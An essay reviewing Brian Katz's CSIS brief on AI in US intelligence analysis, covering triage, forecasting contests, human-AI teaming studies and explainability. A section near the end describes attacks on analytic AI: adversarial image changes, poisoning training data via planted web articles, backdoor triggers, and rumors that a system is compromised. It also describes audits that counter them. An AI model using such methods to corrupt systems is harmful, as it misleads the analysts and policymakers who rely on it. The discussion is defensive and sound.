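# Brian Katz's "The Analytic Edge" on artificial intelligence in intelligence analysis

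## What is "The Analytic Edge", and what problem does it address?

*The Analytic Edge* is a research brief on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in American intelligence analysis. Brian Katz, a former military analyst at the CIA, wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organization in Washington that published it on October 9, 2020. Katz argues that software can take over much of the sorting, searching and monitoring that fills an analyst's day. He thinks analysts should use the time this frees, which he calls "strategic bandwidth," to explain why foreign actors behave as they do and to tell policymakers what that means for the United States, because machines do this work badly.

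According to his CSIS biography, Katz spent a decade at the CIA as an analyst and team chief, and his complaints about shared drives and broken map files seem to draw on that kind of experience. He also served as country director for Syria in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and was a fellow at CSIS from 2018 to 2021. He then advised the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security (2021–22) and its under secretary for research and engineering (2023) on defense and intelligence technology, before returning to CSIS as an adjunct fellow.

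### What an all-source analyst does

The US intelligence community is a federation of government agencies. *How The IC Works*, the community's public guide, currently lists 18. Some officers collect information, and analysts work out what it means.

In *What is Intelligence?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, distinguishes six kinds of source, four of which matter most for Katz's argument. Human intelligence comes from people. The public associates it with spies, though most of it comes from officers who work openly, such as military attachés. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, and imagery from photographs and radar. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from anything public or for sale, such as newspapers, broadcasts, websites and commercial databases. All-source analysis combines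 every available kind to answer a question.

An analyst who covers one country's army receives new reports every day, which analysts call "traffic": intercepts, agents' reports, embassy cables, sensor data and social media posts. These are raw intelligence, meaning that nobody has fully examined them yet. She decides what is new and what to believe, compares it with her agency's existing judgment on the subject (its "analytic line"), and writes a finished product, perhaps a page long, with an assessment and its implications. Her readers may include the president, the National Security Council, cabinet secretaries, military commanders and members of Congress. The best-known such product is the President's Daily Brief. Many of these readers must make a decision by a certain day, and even an excellent paper is of little use to them if it arrives later.

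"Tradecraft" is the analysts' word for the methods and standards they use to weigh evidence, reason, and state their confidence. It is partly habit and partly regulation. Congress required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, and based on all available sources (Belfer Center, 2024). ODNI then wrote formal rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, with five analytic standards and nine more specific tradecraft standards. These rules require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are, distinguish what sources reported from their own assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. Any finding an analyst takes from a machine must meet the same rules, which causes much of the difficulty with AI.

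Katz focuses on strategic intelligence, meaning national-level work for senior officials. *The Intelligence Edge*, an earlier CSIS brief from the same project, set that scope. A typical question is whether mass protests in a country will turn into civil war. Software was already much more advanced at a different kind of problem, such as finding a particular truck for a drone crew.

### More data than anyone can read

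Katz writes of the analyst of 2020, "As data grows exponentially, their capacity to process it grows marginally." He took this diagnosis from the intelligence agencies. In 2019 ODNI published *The AIM Initiative*, a strategy for "augmenting intelligence using machines." Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote in its foreword that the volume of data was growing exponentially but the workforce available to interpret it was not.

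The strategy cites a forecast by the network company Cisco that global web traffic would rise from 1.2 zettabytes in 2016 to 3.3 in 2021 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). It also cites Robert Cardillo, who then ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the agency in charge of satellite imagery. He estimated that, at the pace at which collection was accelerating, the government would need more than eight million imagery analysts, about the population of New York City, to process all of it by 2037. MeriTalk reported that Nancy Morgan, the intelligence community's chief data officer, told an industry forum that the agencies had collected and produced more data in two years than in all the years before.

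Morgan's remark illustrates how exponential growth can outpace a workforce. If the total at least doubles every two years, it will be at least 32 times as large after ten years. A staff of constant size that could once read everything could then read at most about three percent.

Still, these figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most web traffic has no bearing on intelligence and nobody ever planned to have a person inspect every satellite picture. They do show that people cannot review all the material, but the case for AI depends on how much of the unreviewed material would have changed a judgment. Katz does not estimate that amount, and an unclassified estimate may not exist.

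Katz portrays the analyst of 2020 as working across several separate queues of reports, unconnected shared drives, spreadsheets and databases that she fills in by hand, and map files full of errors, with no single display to bring them together. Vendors and managers press new "AI solutions" on her, but few suit strategic analysis. Customers keep making requests and her deadlines stay fixed, so she falls back on a few trusted, tightly restricted sources and familiar methods, and turns in a "good enough" paper more or less on time.

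In Katz's scenario for 2030, if the United States invests, an analyst has almost continual awareness of her subject. She can combine and display material ranging from public to highly classified, and she gives policymakers quick answers rich in data. She considers her predecessor's routine of "read, write, think" a relic. Katz then concedes that he has exaggerated both the present and the future. The present is "not as bleak," he writes, and the future will probably be less smooth. But he still judges that analysts in 2020 were "flatly behind the technology curve."

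The portrait of the analyst in 2020 combines two problems that need different solutions. One is the volume of reports, which software can address directly by ranking, filtering and summarizing them. The other is fragmentation, with information spread across unconnected spreadsheets, drives and queues. Better algorithms do little to fix that. It requires common formats, shared storage and permission to move data between systems. The ODNI strategy says bluntly that AI depends on this foundation and cannot substitute for it. An agency that bought excellent AI without it could leave the analyst little better off.

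Lost time is one problem. Another is that an analyst who relies on a handful of familiar sources will tend to miss evidence against her view. Katz worries in particular about changes in an adversary's behavior that are each too small to stand out in a day's reading but add up to a strategic surprise.

### The task force and its sponsors

The brief came out of the CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force, a year-long project that CSIS (2020) announced on March 5 of that year, with Katz as research director. Its three phases covered the collection, analysis and distribution of intelligence. *The Intelligence Edge* set out the questions in April. CSIS's *The Collection Edge* reported the results of phase one in July, including the reminder that "data is not intelligence." *The Analytic Edge* reported on phase two. The findings on distribution went into the final report, CSIS's *Maintaining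 the Intelligence Edge* (2021), which also turned the brief's findings into numbered recommendations.

Most of the members were former senior officials. Stephanie O'Sullivan, once the second-ranking official at ODNI, was co-chair throughout. CSIS's published member list gives former government or military posts for eleven of the twelve commissioners and describes the twelfth, Amy Zegart, as a scholar at Stanford. The eleven included Cardillo, the source of the eight-million figure; John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA; Jami Miscik, who had run the CIA's analysis; and Jason Matheny, who had directed the intelligence community's research agency.

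The other original co-chair, former CIA deputy director Avril Haines, left at the end of July 2020, ten weeks before *The Analytic Edge* appeared. In November, President-elect Biden picked her as Director of National Intelligence, according to an announcement by CNAS (2020), a think tank on whose board she sat. The Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas, whose director was one of the commissioners, then described the final report as the work of a task force under O'Sullivan and "DNI-designate Avril Haines." *The Analytic Edge* can't be taken as Haines's program for the intelligence community, because she had already left when it appeared and CSIS attributes the views in its briefs to their authors alone.

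Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and Thomson Reuters Special Services (TRSS) paid for the project. All four do business with the government, and at least two had a direct stake in the subject. Redhorse sells data analytics, AI and machine learning services to national security agencies, according to Washington Technology's *Redhorse acquires cyber, engineering provider* (2023). Rebellion Defense, then a start-up about a year old, built AI for defense and national security. It later raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AI Startup Rebellion Defense Brings in $150M*. Its reputation later suffered, and *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (Patja, McBrien and Guyer, 2022) discussed reporting that likened it to Theranos, the failed blood-testing company. More than a dozen technology firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google,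 Microsoft and Palantir, also briefed the task force.

Katz may still be right, and he gives a long section of the brief to the technology's limits, but all this suggests which of his claims need the most outside support. His claim that analysts themselves may be the greatest barrier to adoption suits a company with software to sell. Katz also has a less obvious interest in the opposite direction, since former intelligence officers might be expected to conclude that people like them will keep the most prestigious part of the work.

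### What the brief rests on

In phase two, the task force examined the opportunities and limitations of new technologies for strategic analysis. It held a series of discussions among people from the agencies, technology firms, policy circles and research institutes. According to the final report's appendix on method, the task force also reviewed the literature, held dozens of interviews and briefings over the year, and convened one formal meeting per phase, where commissioners and outside experts commented on the first findings. "The Analytic Edge" has 47 source notes.

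Katz ran no experiment to time analysts with and without a tool, count the errors in machine summaries, or check whether a recommendation system brought up reports that people had missed. He words his claims accordingly, writing that AI "could" triage traffic, flag anomalies, and help predict a leader's response. For most of the claims, a reader cannot tell whether they came from a serving officer or a vendor.

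The April brief, published before the analysis phase, already contains the core of the argument, including the phrase "strategic bandwidth." It covers smarter search, testing analytic lines against data, and handing routine summaries over to machines. The discussions that followed seem to have added many more applications and a fuller account of the obstacles, but they don't appear to have tested the central idea. "The Analytic Edge" is a good record of what experienced people in 2020 thought the tools could do and what they expected to get in the way. It has no data on how much time analysts would save or whether they would spend it on deeper thinking.

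### What "AI" meant in 2020

The final report defines AI broadly, as a computer's ability to do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, but in practice Katz had a handful of techniques in mind. The general technique is machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following written rules. Natural language processing applies such methods to text to identify names, places and events, group reports by topic, and translate or summarize them.

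The third is recommendation algorithms, which online shops use to suggest products. The software records which reports an analyst searches for and reads, learns which features she values, and looks for new reports that share them. It can also suggest reports that colleagues with similar reading habits found useful, a method called collaborative filtering. An analyst who opened an intercept about one adversary might see an agent's report on the same subject that she would not have thought to look for.

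The ODNI strategy called these tools, like all existing AI applications, "narrow," meaning that each was built for a single purpose. Many also needed large sets of examples that people had labeled by hand. A company can hire casual workers online to tag photographs, but an intelligence agency has to use staff and contractors with security clearances to label secret material. Katz thought this labeling would become untenable as the data grew.

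Even these tools were still little used in analysis. In November 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* described AI for intelligence collection and analysis as an area of ongoing research, although the military had already used AI in operations in Iraq and Syria.

Katz was writing in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. He expected software to draft short updates on a war or a crisis for analysts to correct, but he did not describe a single general model that an analyst could question in plain English about almost anything. The CIA now has something close to that for public sources. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, the agency's OSIRIS system uses large language models to summarize open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. When Katz writes that AI cannot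 replicate an analyst's thinking, he is judging the narrow tools of 2020, and he allows that later ones may get better at working out what drives foreign actors.

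## Which parts of intelligence analysis can machines do, and which stay with people?

In the CSIS brief, Katz lists 21 uses for AI, roughly in the order of an analyst's day. In most of them, software processes large numbers of reports and a person decides what they mean. The uses become more ambitious further down the list, and a few of the later ones are hard to reconcile with the limits he sets afterwards.

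### An analyst's day

An analyst's day starts with a queue of new reports. Software would rank them by her priorities and move anything she has marked as critical, or that looks unusual, to the top. It would recommend reports similar to those she has valued before, condense long ones, group them by topic, and tag each with its time, place, people and events. The tags would let her connect an intercept with an embassy cable about the same meeting. She would still set the priorities, choose which reports to read in full, and judge whether to believe them.

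The analyst then searches for information. She may want to know an adversary's strategy toward a neighbor, which hardly any report will state outright. Katz suggests that analysts and data scientists work out together which words tend to go with a strategy and in what order to run the searches. Software would search the databases, extract names, places and events, and file them in a "knowledge base" that updates itself as reports arrive. The analyst would still choose the question and design the filing categories.

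With the material in one place, software can look for patterns. It can map the links between people, organizations and events as a network and suggest who has the most influence. It can also learn what routine activity looks like, such as how many trucks leave a base in a normal week, and flag departures from it. Katz wants analysts to set "tripwires" for small cumulative changes. If the software flags unusual truck movements, the analyst still has to work out whether they are part of an exercise or preparations for war.

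Katz writes that many daily updates on conflict zones are "just summaries of media and other OSINT reports," because secret reporting arrives late. Software could draft these, and analysts could correct them and add context. The clearest case of replacement in his list is long-range political and economic forecasting, where the agencies have a mixed record. He thinks open-source tools might "supplement or even substitute for" analysts there.

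Finally, software can test an analytic line by looking for reports that contradict a draft judgment, checking how accurate earlier judgments were, and proposing other hypotheses. The analyst decides whether the contrary evidence is good enough to change her mind. Katz expects this use to expand as analysts come to trust the algorithms more, so that machine findings could inform the judgment as well as check it.

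Katz also wants models of individual leaders that help predict how they would respond to American policies. This is one of the tasks that are hard to assign to either machines or people, because people want to understand a leader's motives partly to predict his responses, and a tool that made those predictions reliably would meet some of that need.

### Will the protests become a civil war?

Katz splits questions like the one about mass protests and civil war into five smaller ones: what is happening, why, what impact it is having, where it is heading, and what it implies for the United States. He doesn't apply these five questions to the protest example, but it is easy to do so.

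Software could help establish what is happening by translating local news, locating the crowds from social media posts, and spotting in satellite pictures that an armored brigade has left its barracks. Katz sees technology's "immediate value" in this work. He thinks it can also help assess the impact, which in this case might mean closed ports, fuel shortages and desertions from the army.

Katz calls questions about why actors behave as they do "primarily the realm of human experts," since the answers depend on history, context and personalities. In a political crisis, for example, protesters may want cheaper bread or the president gone, and the president may be refusing concessions because he trusts the army to save him or because he expects to go to prison if he leaves office. The outlook falls somewhere in between, because AI may, he writes, get better at working out what drives the actors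 and so help to project where the crisis is heading. Assessing the implications, such as whether Washington should suspend aid or evacuate its embassy, "will remain the unique strength of the human analyst."

Katz hedges about motives but not about implications. He also makes the outlook depend on motives, as if machines had to understand the president to forecast what happens to him. The forecasting results below suggest that machines can make such forecasts without that understanding.

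### Why Katz drew the line there

Apart from doubts about whether analysts can trust and explain a machine's output, Katz gives two main reasons for the limit on what machines can do. First, strategic judgment is hard to specify because it mixes formal method with personal rules of thumb, knowledge of a culture, and intuition built up over years. "If analytic tasks cannot be defined digitally," he writes, "the ability to apply AI will be limited." Second, only cleared staff could label secret training examples.

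General-purpose language models have weakened the labeling argument most. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and described a shift from tools built for one task to models that handle many. They attribute the shift partly to GPT-3, released the same year as Katz's brief. A large enough model can take on a new task from a plain-language description, without further training. An agency that wants its intercepts summarized no longer has to label thousands of them first.

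It still needs some expert-labeled secret material to check whether the summaries are right. That is a much smaller job, but people often skip it even with public data. More than twenty of the studies in the review raise concerns about hallucination, where a model states invented facts, but only one measured how often it happened across a whole open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4 percent, under favorable conditions that others could not reproduce.

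Katz's argument about specification has held up better, though the difficulty has moved from building the tool to judging its output. An analyst can now ask for an assessment of the president's motives in one sentence and get a fluent reply, without anyone having defined the task digitally. But somebody still has to judge the reply. Analysts can use satellite pictures to confirm whether the brigade left its barracks, but they seldom have a confirmed answer to why the president refused to negotiate.

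### What private firms can match

Anyone can buy open-source material, commercial satellite images and commercial signals data, along with the tools to analyze them. Katz therefore expects any trained and equipped organization to cover current events as well as the intelligence agencies, including his old employer, and to do so faster and at a fraction of the cost. An agency that competes on those terms becomes a slightly better "classified CNN." Its value has to come from explaining why events happen, where they are heading and what they imply. The CSIS task force warned in its final report that private intelligence "could rival or even beat" the agencies' work in accuracy and relevance.

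This inference needs another premise, that outsiders are worse at explaining motives. Katz credits analysts' experience and expertise. But universities, newspapers and consultancies also employ people who have studied one country for decades, and some of them used to be intelligence analysts. They don't have access to intercepted phone calls, though, and Katz says elsewhere in the brief that an intercept or a human source may be the only way to discern plans and intentions. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin, starts from the same point, that a policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit people who can.

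If that is right, the agencies' advantage in understanding motives comes at least as much from access to secrets as from insight. They would keep an advantage even if machines became good at interpretation, because someone would still have to obtain the secrets. The advantage would be smaller where there is no secret to obtain, as with a crowd that has not yet decided what it wants.

### Forecasts without motives

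The outlook is the easiest of the five questions to test, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters, without seeing the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, the two sides had 99 questions in common. The contest covered geopolitics, elections and other topics, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The organizers combine the forecasts on each side and score them once the outcomes are known. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

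The bot team lost to the human professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) then reported a loss of 0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result also depended on which bots were on the team, since all 274 together lost by 12 points.

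ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 its organizers found that several AI systems performed statistically indistinguishably from "superforecasters," people with exceptional forecasting records. They last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Some of the questions come from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, and are similar to Katz's example.

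Machines can therefore do much of the forecasting, at least over the few months that the Metaculus questions cover. This does not refute Katz, who was more willing to hand forecasting to machines than most of the other tasks he discusses, but it weakens the idea that machines must understand motives before they can forecast well.

The instructions that Metaculus gives its own bots for yes-or-no questions show how a forecast can do without them. Before it states a probability, the bot has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions recommend extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. They never ask what anybody wants. (These are not the strongest bots. None of them made the top ten in the spring.)

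Such a bot might put the chance of civil war at 8 percent, mainly because few protest movements end in one. Forecasts like that could be very accurate across a hundred countries, and 8 percent may be enough for an official who only has to decide whether to move embassy staff. But an official who wants to change the odds needs to know why the president is holding out. A quiet word with his generals might move him if he is counting on the army, while an offer of exile might work if he is afraid of prison. The forecast is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to choose between these policies.

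Language models may be good at telling these two presidents apart. The contests score probabilities, so they leave that open.

### A test on analysts' own work

Intelligence agencies publish little about how well AI does their analysts' work, but companies that track hackers do similar work and publish more. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, built a test from the daily routine of professional threat analysts. These analysts decide which articles about cyberattacks deserve attention, search for more information on each incident, and write a report. They estimate that one incident usually takes several hours.

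Experts triaged 488 articles for the test. Another 55 were used as starting points for searches, and 412 were used for written accounts of who was behind an attack and how it happened. The four models are old by the standards of late 2026: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with extra training on security material.

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, extra training | GPT-4o-mini, extra training |
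|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: share of worthwhile articles kept | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Triage: share of kept articles that were worthwhile | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Search: pages with new information, per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Technical traces, such as malicious files: precision | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Attackers' methods: precision | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
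| How the attack happened: accuracy, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Who was behind it: accuracy, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The triage rows are directly relevant to Katz's first use. The ratios are consistent with a set containing 99 worthwhile articles. If that set was all 488 articles, GPT-4o kept 98 of the 99, along with 175 that the experts would have discarded. An analyst would then read 273 articles instead of 488 and miss one worthwhile article. That is a useful reduction, but she would still have to weed out the other 175.

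The models explained how an attack happened better than they described who was behind it, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the "who" depending more on inference. This only loosely resembles Katz's line between what and why. A hacker's identity is not his motive, and the experts typically complained that a text was accurate but thin, which points to missing background more than to bad inference. There are also two reasons to treat the scores with care. GPT-4o graded the texts and was also one of the models tested, although after adjustment the graders' verdicts matched those of human experts more than 95 percent of the time. And o3-mini and the retrained GPT-4o have almost identical scores on all six criteria for the "who" task, which looks like a copying error.

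The team closed part of the gap by building a system that searches for further sources, checks technical details against outside databases, and takes in analysts' feedback. With it, the weaker retrained model's score on the "who" rose from 2.4 to 3.7. For technical traces, the paper's text gives a gain of 26 percentage points in precision, but its table shows two to five. One anecdote is closer to what Katz hoped for. The system pointed out that many routers of a certain make had shipped with a blank administrator password, which attackers had exploited. The expert who reviewed the case had missed this despite reading several articles about it.

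### Do people and machines do better together?

Katz expects an analyst armed with AI to offer "unmatched insight," which implies that the two should do better together than either would alone. In experiments, however, people working with AI have not, on average, outperformed both people alone and AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The results depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together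 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks, but this finding is exploratory and can't show that the division of labor was the cause.

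This partly supports Katz's proposal to split a question into parts and give each to whichever handles it better, the analyst or the machine. But in several of the uses he describes, the analyst decides whether to accept a machine's answer, which tends to reduce accuracy when the machine is better at the task. If AI systems become better than analysts at judging the outlook, an analyst who adjusts their probabilities may well make them less accurate. An agency could still want her to answer for the judgment, but it could no longer say that she makes it more accurate. The experiments are a weaker guide for judging motives, because most of them used tasks with answers that someone could check.

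Palmieri and colleagues recommend a division much like Katz's, in which models collect and sort information while analysts verify, report and support decisions. They recommend this because nobody has tested the autonomous systems well enough to rely on them. Better testing could remove that reason, but Katz's case for having people work out the implications doesn't depend on how well the systems have been tested.

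### Machines as partners or decision-makers

Some writers think this division of work is temporary. Six weeks before Katz's brief appeared, Anthony Vinci, a former official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argued in *The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that machines would become "intelligence consumers, decision-makers, and even targets" of other machines' spying. The subject would still be human politics and war, but the machines would work at a speed and scale that "human-driven intelligence" could not match. If he is right, machines on both sides may act before a human analyst has finished explaining why something is happening.

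Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, describe a more gradual shift in three phases. The article appeared in the CIA's journal but gives the writers' own views. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer who directed the agency's Digital Futures office. In the first phase, which is close to Katz's scheme, AI automates repetitive work while officers supervise it and check the results. In the second, AI becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data and even synthesizes new data to fill gaps, while officers guide the hypotheses. In the third, it is a "strategic partner" that monitors world events, develops strategies, and finds and exploits openings to influence adversaries. People keep oversight and make the final decisions.

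"The Analytic Edge" is a proposal that reports no trials, and it acknowledges that its ideas depend on substantial advances in AI. Two parts need more explanation. Using synthetic data to fill gaps in reporting would make it harder for analysts to follow the rule that they must separate what sources reported from their own assumptions. It is also unclear how people would make the final decision about an opening that AI "autonomously detects and exploits."

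Katz's texts offer a partial reply. He would mostly agree with the first phase, and he accepted that machine findings might one day inform judgments. The final report, whose research he directed, calls fitting new technology into existing missions "wholly insufficient over the long term." Katz writes that analysis gets its value from its effect on policymakers and their trust in it, so analysts must be able to explain how a machine contributed. This requirement applies to any machine partner, but not to Vinci's machines that consume intelligence and act on it, because the brief assumes throughout that a person will read the product.

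## When should an analyst trust a machine's finding?

Katz argues in the CSIS brief that an analyst can use a machine's finding only if she can explain how the machine reached it. She has a duty to show readers the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind a judgment, so if an algorithm supplied part of that judgment, she has to know the algorithm's logic, assumptions and biases too. Many of the most sophisticated systems are "black boxes," meaning that it is hard or impossible to explain how they turn inputs into results. An analyst who relies on one can't fully explain her judgment to readers, and Katz concludes that its findings are "untrustworthy and unusable."

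### What the analytic standards require

The duty comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Belfer Center traces the directive's standards to a 2004 law that drew on the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. The directive does not mention AI, but several of its rules plainly apply to a machine's output. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, including gaps, age and possible deception. They must also support every judgment with evidence and "coherent reasoning."

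That last rule is the hardest to meet with a black-box model, because "the model rates a coup as likely" is not a reason to expect a coup. But Directive 203 doesn't require an analyst to know a source's inner workings. She can't inspect a human agent's mind, so when she cites him she reports what access he has, how accurate he has been, and why he might lie. She could describe a model in much the same way, by its data, its record on similar questions, and the conditions known to cause errors.

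Katz objects to a lack of transparency about the chain of evidence, where and how analysts used AI, and the conditions under which its results hold. Even with an opaque system, an agency can record where it used AI and learn a good deal about those conditions by testing. The chain of evidence may also be available, since a search tool can list the reports it found without revealing how it ranked them. Katz's conclusion fits a model that delivers a judgment with no evidence the analyst can examine, but it is too strong for many of the sorting and searching tasks he wants to hand over to AI.

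### What an alert is worth

An analyst who doesn't understand how a tool works needs to know its error rates and what share of reports matter. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 10,000 new reports matter, and a tool catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. She gets 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so any one alert has about an 8 percent chance of being right. In ODNI's prescribed terms for probability, a flagged report is "very unlikely" to matter.

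A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 99 percent accurate, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate. Although the analyst can't treat an alert as a finding, the tool is still very useful because she reads 109 reports instead of 10,000 and finds nine of the ten that matter.

To work out the 8 percent, she needed the tool's catch rate, its false-alarm rate, and the share of reports that matter. That share depends on her own queue, so no vendor can supply it. If 100 of the 10,000 reports mattered, the same tool would give 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about half its alerts would be right. She also needs to know what material the testers used. A tool tested on news articles might wrongly flag 3 percent of intercepts and produce about 300 false alerts.

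The tenth report is harder to find because it sits among about 9,900 that the tool did not flag. If she read 500 of those at random, she would have only a 5 percent chance of finding it. A better check is to run the tool on an old queue, where analysts now know which reports mattered, and see what it missed. She may be able to tolerate random misses, but not repeated misses of reports about a new kind of operation, because those are the reports she most needs.

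This requires testing the machine on the agency's own material, against answers that are already established, though analysts do not need an explanation of the algorithm.

### Patterns that nobody can check

Katz recommends deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, to find patterns that analysts could never find by hand. These networks are among the most opaque tools available, and later in the brief he calls opaque findings unusable. He doesn't reconcile his recommendation with this objection.

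An analyst can treat a machine's findings as leads. Suppose a model links an obscure trading company to a missile program. The analyst pulls the shipping records and ownership papers, and if they confirm the link, she cites them, so her readers don't have to trust the model. This works when a connection is hard to find but easy to check, which is probably true of much of the network analysis Katz has in mind.

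Checking a finding against its source documents works less well for the weak signals Katz most wants to catch. A model might report that an army has changed its habits on the basis of small differences in 4,000 truck movements. No single movement shows the change, so the analyst has no single document to check. She can look for other signs, such as canceled leave, and check how often the model raised the same alarm in years when nothing happened. If it seldom did, the alarm is evidence, and she can report it along with the model's record. If there is no record and nothing else supports the alarm, Katz's rule seems right and she should keep the alarm out of the product, though she might still ask for more satellite pictures.

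Treating findings as leads also doesn't help with what a tool leaves out. An analyst who reads only what the tool surfaces is trusting that it left out nothing important.

### The analyst's own bias

Katz points out that analysts introduce some of the bias in a machine's finding when they frame the problem, design the model and choose its data. Suppose an analyst believes that the protests in her country are about the price of bread. She gives a model ten years of data on prices, wages and unrest, and it finds that prices drive unrest. It had no data on quarrels inside the army, so it could not have found that those mattered more. The finding mostly reflects her own assumption, even though it looks like independent confirmation. Under Directive 203 she should state that assumption openly, since the argument depends on it. Katz doubts that policymakers will easily understand such biases even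 when analysts disclose them.

The personalized feeds Katz proposes could make this worse. They also work against his proposal for software that surfaces the "countervailing reports" an analyst has missed or discounted. A feed that learns from her reading can't easily distinguish reports she skipped as irrelevant from those she skipped as unwelcome. If she habitually skips reports of splits in the army, she will see fewer of them. Katz would extend this learning across teams and agencies, so her colleagues might see fewer too.

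An agency can use both tools if it keeps them separate. One can rank an analyst's daily queue by her reading history, while the other ignores that history and searches for reports that contradict her draft judgment. Managers could justify requiring this search because analysts must already consider contrary information and acknowledge it in the product when it is significant. The search would take time, and some of the contrary reports would be false or planted.

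Analysts also have a bias of their own, a preference for secret reporting. Katz accepts that secrets may be the only guide to an adversary's plans, but he objects to the delay in waiting for them. If local videos already show an armored brigade on the move, an analyst who waits for a classified report to confirm it may reach the policymaker after the decision. The preference matters for AI because much of what the tools can process is public, and an analyst who doubts open sources will also doubt what a machine finds in them.

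Deepfakes make some of that doubt reasonable, but secret agents can lie too. Directive 203 requires analysts to assess the credibility of each source and doesn't rank sources by classification. Since December 2024, analysts have had clearer instructions for assessing public material. Federal News Network reported that a new ODNI standard covers how to describe an open source's credibility and how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI services. The standard applies to all-source analysis and specialized open-source reports.

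### Fakes, poisoned data and rumors

Analysts have always had to ask whether a report is accurate, but Katz writes that they can no longer take its authenticity for granted either. A fabricated recording may fool them, and he expects fakes to turn up in classified as well as public material. An adversary might also target the software by altering an image in a way a person would hardly notice but that makes a program mistake a missile launcher for a bus.

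In "poisoning," an attacker slips false examples into the data from which a model learns. If the model learns from the open web, the attacker may not have to break into anything. He could publish hundreds of articles that describe a weapons plant as a fertilizer factory, which might then be collected as training data. A hacker who got into the system could manipulate its results directly. Katz fears that agencies in a hurry to adopt AI will skimp on the security testing that might catch either attack.

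Katz also describes how an adversary could attack an AI system without access to it, by convincing analysts that it is compromised. They would stop using it, and the adversary would gain about as much as if it had broken the system. A forged document or a well-placed boast might be enough to convince them. Distrust is therefore a vulnerability too, and general warnings to be careful with AI would only make analysts more distrustful.

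An agency can best answer such a rumor by checking it. It can keep a set of questions with known answers off the network and rerun them regularly to see whether the results have changed. This won't catch everything, since an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. But without any test results, officials could neither confirm nor dispel the rumor. The intelligence community's directive on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), now requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected changes in performance, and track where each model came from.

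### Do explanations help?

Software that explains itself might solve the problem of opacity. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a test of several kinds of explainable AI (XAI) on 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time.

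He and colleagues randomly divided the participants into five groups. One saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard that explained it, showing, for example, how much the applicant's income had counted and what change would have reversed the result. Two groups got the same explanations through a chatbot with preset questions, and one of these chatbots steered people back to the factors they had named in their own first decision. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot.

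| Group | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Preset chatbot | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Preset chatbot, steered to own factors | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 45 |
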